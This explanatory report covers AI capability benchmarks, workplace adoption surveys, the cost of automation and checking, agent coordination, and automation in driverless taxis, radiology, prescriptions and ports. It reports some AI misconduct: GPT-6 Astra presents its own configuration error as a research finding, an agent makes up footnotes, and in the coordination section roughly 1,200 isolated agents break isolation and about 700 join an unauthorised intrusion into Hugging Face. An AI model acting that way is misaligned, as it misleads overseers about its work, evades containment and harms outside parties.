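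The models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time horizons for other kinds of work can be far shorter. Epoch AI cites a finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In the Remote Labor Index, AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. It could finish in minutes coding or digital art that takes people hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A single time horizon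 is therefore not enough to measure what share of remote work AI can do.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI on three difficult tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. Asked to rebuild the interactive web page for Epoch's *GATE* model, Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about 40 comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into Epoch's newsletter software but made up the footnotes.

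*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. The trial covered five kinds of work, including graphic design and research planning, and used the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could leave a task to AI only if the AI met all of the requirements.

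The missing 35% may be the hardest part. For example, AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. To catch the mistake, an employee would have had to understand the experiment.

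The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay flat while AI does more and more of Epoch's work.

In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it can complete two-fifths of the freelance projects. This is probably partly because the freelance briefs contain all the information needed to do the work, whereas Epoch's tasks require AI to gather some of it. Epoch is a single small research organisation, so its results may not apply to other offices.

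### Work outside the tests

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that AI can do all remote work.

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR hires workers with little background knowledge of them, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers. Someone who has spent months in a job knows things that a brief would leave out, such as which customer's complaints are serious or why the firm abandoned a similar plan last year. A task that takes METR's workers two hours might take that person much less time.

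Freelance projects are also limited to work that someone can describe and hand to a stranger. Employees do many things that nobody would post as a project, such as noticing that an order looks wrong or deciding which problem to tackle first.

The tests measure how often AI fails but not how much harm the failures cause. While ChatGPT's agent was adding the made-up footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could step in. In a test, sending the article by mistake would count the same as a missing footnote. Employers also need someone to answer for serious errors, which limits how much work they can leave unsupervised even when the average quality is high.

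All these tests involve work on a computer. Physical work is harder to assess. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on a simulated robotics benchmark called RoboDojo Sim and reported a score of 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The improvement gives some support to Cotra's view that software for robots is getting better quickly, but the simulation doesn't include hardware problems such as worn motors and broken grippers.

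The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI finishes work that a client would accept. The robotics score comes from a simulation, which can't measure how often a real robot would do that in an unfamiliar kitchen or on a building site. So although the robotics score is higher than Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the index, physical work isn't necessarily closer to automation than remote work.

### Why a score of 100% has no clear date

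The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Several simple curves fit those two points, but they imply very different dates for reaching 100%.

| If the score | It reaches 90% in | It reaches 100% in |
|---|---|---|
| keeps doubling every three months | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| rises by the same number of points each month | February 2028 | May 2028 |
| follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve | August 2027 | never (99% in May 2028) |

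The scores between those two points don't follow any of the curves closely. Fable 5.1 scored only two points more than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score. A human professional might not score 100% either, because the judges would sometimes prefer the original freelancer's version.

Time horizons have no maximum, so a forecaster has to choose a length that would count as full automation. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes five to six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would complete year-long tasks with 50% success around the middle of 2028, and with 80% success during 2029. But these dates apply only to software projects with clear goals, and they assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last.

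*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests that assumption by reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular, so recent doublings are a better basis for forecasts than the whole trend. They still provide little evidence about tasks lasting months, which are far longer than most tasks in the data.

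Even if AI passed every existing test, people would move on to the tasks it still couldn't do. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If AI wrote better ones, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions. Ho gives AI an even chance of doing the last of his three tasks by about early 2029, but he expects to keep his job for several years after AI can do large parts of it.

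## Adoption in firms: cost, trust and reorganisation

Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that a quarter of American workplaces were using AI by late 2026, and that the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. Other recent surveys give figures from 15% to nearly 90%, because they count different things. All these surveys measure use, which can be far more widespread than automation.

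### What the surveys count

The workplace figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which gets about 20,000 replies every two weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, which also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that reported use was 47% higher under the new wording in professional services and 159% higher in manufacturing, so older figures aren't comparable with newer ones.

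The share of businesses using AI was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and it has since risen faster than businesses predicted. In 2023, by contrast, businesses expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports.

The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% said they used AI in their job, 30% said they used it at least a few times a week and 15% said they used it daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Gallup's samples are large, with 23,717 employees in the February round (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*).

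In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this with data from the payments company Ramp, which counts a business as an adopter in any month when it paid for an AI product. Allen adds a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which weights each firm by its number of employees.

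| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, second quarter 2026 | US employees | Daily use at work | 15% |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US workplaces | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup, second quarter 2026 | US employees | Use at work a few times a year or more | 52% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI that month | 56% |
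| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employees | The firm has adopted AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some surveys count every firm equally and others weight firms by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% weighted by employment.

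*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found, using Census data collected around the end of 2025, that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. The Atlanta figure of 78% dates from about the same time and is also weighted by employment, yet it is more than twice as high. The wording of the question and the choice of respondent must therefore also matter a great deal. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

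A firm can count as an AI user even if it uses AI very little. Among the adopters in Bonney and colleagues' study, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions. Most firms used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. This fits Korinek and colleagues' estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of all human tasks in mid-2026.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That is roughly one for every 800 American workers. The count excludes vacancies that companies leave unfilled, so the effect on jobs is probably larger.

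Effects on profit are also limited. *The companies getting the most from AI* (Estrada, 2026) reports that 37% of companies in McKinsey's survey had seen some effect, the same share as a year earlier. The companies that gained most were changing how they organised work. Most employees have seen little such change. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how they worked with colleagues. Most firms seem to have adopted AI without yet reorganising work around it, much as early electric factories installed new motors but kept the old floor plan.

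### When automation pays

A firm saves money by automating a task if

wages saved > running the AI + checking its work + redoing its failures + integration

where integration means connecting the AI to the firm's data, software and procedures, and keeping those connections working.

A hypothetical office handles 10,000 insurance claims a year. Each claim takes an employee half an hour and costs the firm $18, at $36 an hour. An AI system can process one for $1. An employee then spends ten minutes checking the result, which costs $6, and redoes the one claim in ten that the AI gets wrong, which adds an average of $1.80 per claim. Integration costs $60,000 a year, or $6 a claim. The total is $14.80, so the office saves $3.20 on each claim.

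| Situation | Cost per claim with AI | Saving against $18 |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $14.80 | $3.20 |
| The AI costs nothing to run | $13.80 | $4.20 |
| The AI fails on 1% of claims instead of 10% | $13.18 | $4.82 |
| The office handles only 5,000 claims | $20.80 | −$2.80 |
| 5,000 claims, and integration costs a tenth as much | $10.00 | $8.00 |

In this example, free AI would save the firm only another dollar per claim. Cheaper integration would help more, especially for small firms, which spread the cost over fewer claims.

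Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT applied a similar test to computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). One of their examples was a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the cost of building and maintaining a vision system. Across the economy, they found that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks AI could do went to tasks that would be cheaper to automate. The Penn Wharton forecast uses the same percentage for AI in general.

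That result is now mostly outdated because it was based on the assumption that firms had to train a system for each task. A general model can now inspect a photograph of flour without being trained for that task, but someone at the bakery still has to take the photograph and decide what to do about the answer.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. But firms also give AI longer jobs as it improves. *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (Blake, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of each workflow handled by AI agents will rise more than fivefold through 2028. Gartner attributes this to more complex workflows. If the price per token halved over that time, a fivefold rise in cost would mean each workflow used ten times as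 many tokens.

Some companies already find these costs a problem. According to Blake, Microsoft cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third from a projected annual bill of over $1 billion, and moved staff to its own GitHub Copilot. TechRadar's *Well it's about time* reports that 20% of organisations in McKinsey's survey said operating costs had constrained their use of AI. But higher spending per workflow doesn't necessarily make automation less worthwhile, because a workflow that costs five times as much to run may replace twenty times as much labour.

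### Why people still check the work

Dropping the checks would bring the cost of a claim down to $7, plus whatever damage the undetected errors caused. Whether the office should do this depends on how often the AI fails and how much each failure costs. If q is the failure rate, checking every claim is worthwhile as long as an undetected error costs more than

$18 + $6 ÷ q

If the AI fails on 10% of claims, checking its work is worthwhile only when an error would cost the firm more than $78. The threshold rises to $618 at a failure rate of 1% and about $6,000 at 0.1%. If an error led to a $100,000 lawsuit, the firm should keep checking until the AI failed on fewer than about six claims in 100,000. Greater reliability therefore saves the firm little until it can stop checking, when the savings become large.

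A firm remains responsible for the work it sells, whether people or AI did it. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000, because a report it had prepared partly with AI cited publications that did not exist. Checking the references would have cost Deloitte far less than the refund.

People can misjudge how much time they spend checking AI's work. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on about half. They took 19% longer with AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its code, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those AI tools are now out of date, and in early 2026 METR thought AI had probably begun to speed up such programmers. METR had trouble measuring the effect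 because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

AI could check other AI's work much more cheaply than people could. But copies of the same model tend to have the same weaknesses, so a second copy may miss the errors the first one makes. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge on freelance projects, for example, the AI was far more lenient than the human judges. Checking is most reliable where a mechanical test exists, such as whether a program runs or accounts balance.

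### Software as the fast case

Software development has many such tests. A programmer can also undo a bad change in minutes, and the work is already in a form that AI can read. Automation has gone further in software than in any other sector, particularly at the companies that build AI. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

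Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer who describes a change, rejects the AI's first attempt and points out a flaw in the second has steered the change without writing any of the code. The time engineers spend steering and reviewing therefore limits how much AI can speed them up.

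Other companies are well behind. In McKinsey's survey, about two in ten organisations are scaling up coding agents, rising to 31% of the larger ones (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Coding agents are already affecting the software market, since 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own.

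Agents are used much less outside office work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents in the same survey were scaling up agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. A factory can't undo a batch of wrongly cut parts the way a software team can restore an earlier version of its code. The pace of change in software is therefore a poor guide to sectors where errors are expensive and hard to reverse.

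### Coordination between agents

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, offer another reason why capable AI has changed the economy so little. Organisations do most of the economy's work, and an organisation's output depends on how well its members work together. Imas and colleagues therefore separate competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. In their main example, a firm with m workers produces, per worker,

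competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where c is the workers' average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last term is the growing cost of meetings, handovers and conflicting aims. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

workers. A score of 0.75, typical of people in the example, gives a best size of six. At 0.9 it is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so AI agents that became twice as skilled would produce twice as much each but would still work best in small groups.

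People can also outperform more competent AI by combining different strengths. In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Because both skills are essential, each specialist alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. Copies of one model can't gain this way because they all have the same strengths.

Imas and colleagues argue that AI coordinates poorly, citing 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks. In another study, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and most of the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

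The 2025 results come from models that are now old. The paper also describes a more recent case, which is harder to interpret. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and sent 70,000 messages. About 700 agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination, since the agents were acting on false beliefs and neglecting their assigned tasks. It also suggests that hundreds of agents can already organise themselves around a shared aim.

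If AI coordination improves, human jobs could disappear suddenly. In one run of the model, the AI's task skills stay fixed while its coordination score rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All-human firms survive until the score reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms undercut them and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. In another run, the coordination score stays at 0.96, and a mixed firm replaces its specialists gradually as the AI's skills improve. An increase in skill of about 10% is enough to replace them all. The model has no time scale, so either change could take months or decades. Both runs assume that people won't work for less than it costs to run one copy of the AI.

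Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. In the model, AI that merely matches the average person at tasks and coordination lowers specialists' pay by 30%, though nobody loses a job.

### What superintelligence would change

Superintelligence would remove the coordination problem by definition in this model, because Imas and colleagues reserve the term for AI that beats every human at both the tasks and coordination, and has a coordination score above 1. Chopra (2026) argues in *Intelligence is in the Interaction* that better reasoning doesn't fix coordination. Chopra starts from Fishbanks, a game in which six companies fish the same ocean and each can earn more by sending out more boats. Those companies are rivals, whereas copies of one model inside a single firm could share a goal and their complete working notes, so Chopra's argument applies better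 to markets than to firms.

Superintelligence could also lower most of the costs in the break-even test. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, which in the insurance example would make automation profitable even for the smaller office. Checking would still take time, because the firm has to collect evidence to show customers and managers that the system is reliable. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one case in n, a firm needs to see about 3n cases in a row without a failure. For one failure in 100,000, that is 300,000 cases, or 30 years of claims at the office in the example.

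A thousand such offices using the same model could collect that evidence in 11 days if they shared their records. Human employees can't build trust this way, because one accountant's good record is little evidence that the next will be reliable. But pooling works only if the cases are similar and someone notices the errors soon, and a flaw in a building's foundations might not show for ten years. A new version of the model would also need a new record.

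Managers have other reasons to wait. Companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until economic downturns, according to Goldman research described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some sceptics think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, Lichtenberg reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. A superintelligent adviser might not change managers' minds, but a much cheaper competitor could put their firms out of business. In Imas and colleagues' sudden case, AI-only firms enter the market and human firms close without any manager deciding to automate.

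How long that takes depends on how fast the new firms can grow. A firm that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its sales every year needs six to seven years to take all of it, and one that doubles every three months needs 20 months. A firm selling software or bookkeeping could plausibly manage the faster pace, since it can expand by renting more computers. A chain of garages or care homes would also need premises, equipment and machines that can do the physical work.

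Managers would probably lose control of the pace of automation in office services soon after superintelligence arrived. Customers would keep more control, because an AI-only firm can grow only as fast as people and other firms agree to buy from it. They would be slowest to agree where mistakes are serious and take years to appear, and they would want to know who was legally liable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the institutions that such markets would need as an open question for economists. People would have to agree on those institutions before many customers felt safe.

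## Regulated sectors: driving, medicine and ports

Regulators, lawmakers and unions, as well as customers and managers, help decide when AI takes over a job. A driverless taxi company needs permits, the law requires a doctor for most medical decisions, and dockworkers on the American East Coast have a contract that bans fully automated machinery. The history of each sector shows how long permission took and whether the lack of it was what held automation back.

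### Driverless taxis

Google began its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009.

| Date | Step | What had held it back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | First ride on public roads with nobody at the wheel, in Austin | Technology |
| December 2018 | Paid rides near Phoenix, with a safety driver | Technology |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix | Reliability |
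| August 2023 | Paid driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco | Permits and harder streets |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas | Cars, money and local preparation |

For most of the first decade, the cars were not good enough. After that, rules delayed them more in some places than in others. Arizona required little more than a statement from companies that their cars met certain conditions. California required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and charging for rides. Waymo got California's first permit to test without a driver in October 2018, but it could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until almost five years later. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on than suburban Phoenix's, so permits explain only part of the 34 months between the launches in the two cities.

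Regulators can also take permission back. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. In February 2024 the state also suspended Waymo's application to expand to Los Angeles, but approved it on 1 March.

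New York still does not allow commercial robotaxis. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test a few cars with a specialist behind the wheel. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state, because the legislature did not support it.

Waymo has grown quickly where it has permission to operate. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that it was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone by September 2026. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so cost may also come to limit its growth.

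Waymo starts with small fleets in new cities. It opened public service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated that Denver had only dozens of cars, while the San Francisco area had more than 1,200 (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo was also preparing to enter about a dozen more American cities and ten other countries (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

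Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would mean doubling its fleet every six months. The fleet would still be less than 0.01% of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States.

### The safety record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own analysis, they had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. They had about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with an expected 1,020. They had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

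The comparison adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. But Quartz notes that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to measure well. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

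Better safety evidence has not settled where driverless cars may operate. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, with two collisions serious enough for a human driver to report to the police. California allowed paid service across San Francisco later that year, when Waymo had driven only a few million driverless miles. New York's legislature rejected paid driverless service three years later, when the record was far longer. Taxi drivers there objected that they could lose their jobs, which a good safety record does not address.

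### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 950 AI tools for radiology. Most do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke or measuring a lump in the lung.

The strongest trial evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and in general only the riskiest scans went to a second radiologist. Clinics found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings. In results published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76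 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI was missing many dangerous cancers.

A 44% cut from two readings per scan leaves about 1.1. Nearly all the remaining work therefore came from having one person read every scan, and the trial did not test removing that reading.

In the United States, federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, and states license only people to practise medicine. Europe has allowed slightly more automation. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European certification for a system that reports on chest X-rays by itself, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence.

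Payment and liability also keep radiologists involved. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, generally pays for the radiologist's reading and nothing extra for AI, with a few exceptions. A hospital therefore has to recover the software's cost from saved time, while still paying someone to sign the report. That person can be sued for a mistake, and using AI can make them more likely to lose. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 56% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed without using AI. The share rose to 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

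Radiologists' jobs have not disappeared. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. Demand for scans keeps growing, and reading them is only part of a radiologist's job. It took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2013 study in Vancouver. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but not about the direction.

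The rules don't fully explain this, because most of the cleared tools could not replace a radiologist even if the law allowed it. If a system could read every kind of scan, the signature requirement would be the main reason to keep a person in the reading room.

### Diagnosis and prescriptions without a doctor

Regulators have sometimes let AI make a medical decision alone. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result that no specialist has to check. The company behind it started in 2010, so authorisation took eight years of development and testing, including a trial with 900 patients.

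Few clinics used the test at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 claims for this kind of test in a large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes and need regular eye examinations. There was no standard billing code until 2021, and clinics also had to buy a camera and fit the test into their appointments.

Utah has tried a faster route. In 2024 its legislature created an office that can waive some rules so that companies can test AI (KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*). On 6 January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription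 Renewals* (2026) puts the initial list at 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't renew prescriptions for addictive drugs or change a treatment.

The pilot was therefore permitted less than two years after the office was created. It also needed federal regulators to tolerate it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene.

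About three months into Utah's programme for renewing prescriptions with Doctronic's AI, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fortune's (2026) report that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required" was premature. According to Healthesystems, the plan had three phases over 12 months, and a physician would review the first 250 patients' renewals. The office knew of no serious safety incident, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

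In early data, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and its mistakes tended to be on the cautious side, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. But with only 250 patients, even if no patient came to serious harm, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the response the state sent the next day, Utah DOPL and OAIP's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). News From The States reports that the state refused but said it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety targets. The American College of Physicians (ACP)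 opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

Some of the criticism led to changes. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, pointed out that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Utah later reported that an outside evaluation had begun and that Doctronic was clarifying who would be liable.

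*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah had pilots with three more companies, and two large health systems had signed on. The state had also asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. One longer-term idea is to license AI somewhat as states license doctors, starting with a supervised "digital residency."

### Ports

Port automation is older than the current kind of AI. A terminal in Rotterdam began moving containers with driverless vehicles in 1993. In 2017, China opened large automated terminals at Qingdao and Shanghai, where a few people in a control room supervise cranes and vehicles.

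At ports on the American East and Gulf Coasts, a union contract bans equipment that works without any human involvement until September 2030, as the previous contract did. Terminals can add semi-automated cranes if they also add union jobs. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024 and soon won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, but the union and employers did not settle the automation terms until January 2025.

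The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008, but by the early 2020s only three terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, the country's busiest port complex, had automated much of their work. One reason is cost, as the automated terminal at Long Beach took about $1.5 billion to build.

The effect on jobs is disputed even there. An employer-funded study found that dockworkers' paid hours grew by 31.5% at two automated terminals, compared with 13.9% at other terminals nearby. A study for the union estimated that automation at the same two terminals eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both could be right, because a terminal that handles more cargo can need more hours in total even if it needs fewer per container.

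Automated terminals abroad have often performed worse than their owners hoped. In 2018 McKinsey found that automation had cut operating costs by 15 to 35% but also lowered productivity by 7 to 15%. The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. In the World Bank's ranking of ports by how quickly they turn ships around, Shanghai's Yangshan port came first in 2023, and Salalah in Oman, which uses conventional cranes with human operators, came second.

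So the contract has probably held American ports back less than its critics suggest. That could change by 2030. McKinsey blamed poor data, a lack of skilled staff and badly coordinated operations, and AI could plausibly help with all three. If automated terminals became much faster as well as cheaper, the contract would be the main obstacle to automation on the East Coast.

### Whether competition defeats the rules

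Binder argues that regulation will slow automation but can't stop it. If one state bans robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, every other country would still be free to use robots, and the temptation to do so would grow each year. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

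Binder's argument is strongest where production can move. A company that makes machine tools can choose a permissive state and sell to everyone. A taxi ride in Manhattan can't be supplied from Phoenix, so New York loses little business by refusing driverless cars. Cargo for New York could go through a Canadian port, but the extra journey by land costs money. A scan can be sent abroad in seconds, but Medicare won't pay for a reading done there, which closes off foreign competition.

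Permissive places can still influence others by example. Phoenix had driverless taxis almost three years before San Francisco, and Utah's pilot programs are attracting companies. Neither case proves that other governments have to follow.

Governments have also held back profitable technologies for decades. About nine-tenths of American maize and soya comes from genetically modified seed, while European farmers grow almost none. Europe could manage without growing these crops because it could import American and Brazilian soya for its animals. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, during an energy crisis, and can buy electricity from its neighbours.

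These choices cost each economy a little, but refusing full automation would eventually cost a great deal. If one country doubled its output every year and another grew by 3%, the ratio of the first country's output to the second's would grow about 28-fold in five years. The second could import cheap machines and goods, much as Europe imports soya, but it couldn't safely depend on a rival for weapons. Military competition is therefore the strongest part of Binder's case, but also the part on which the history of crops and power stations provides the least evidence.

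A cautious government could also refuse automation for some time before its country fell far behind, because the first doubling would take several years even in a country that allowed everything. Rules that only delay automation could still keep people in many jobs for years.

### Slowing AI development itself

Some leaders of AI companies now want rules on AI development. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares.

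Amodei (2026) then outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, it would cover only companies at or near the frontier and would let the government or licensed testers block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. This partly answers Karpf. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

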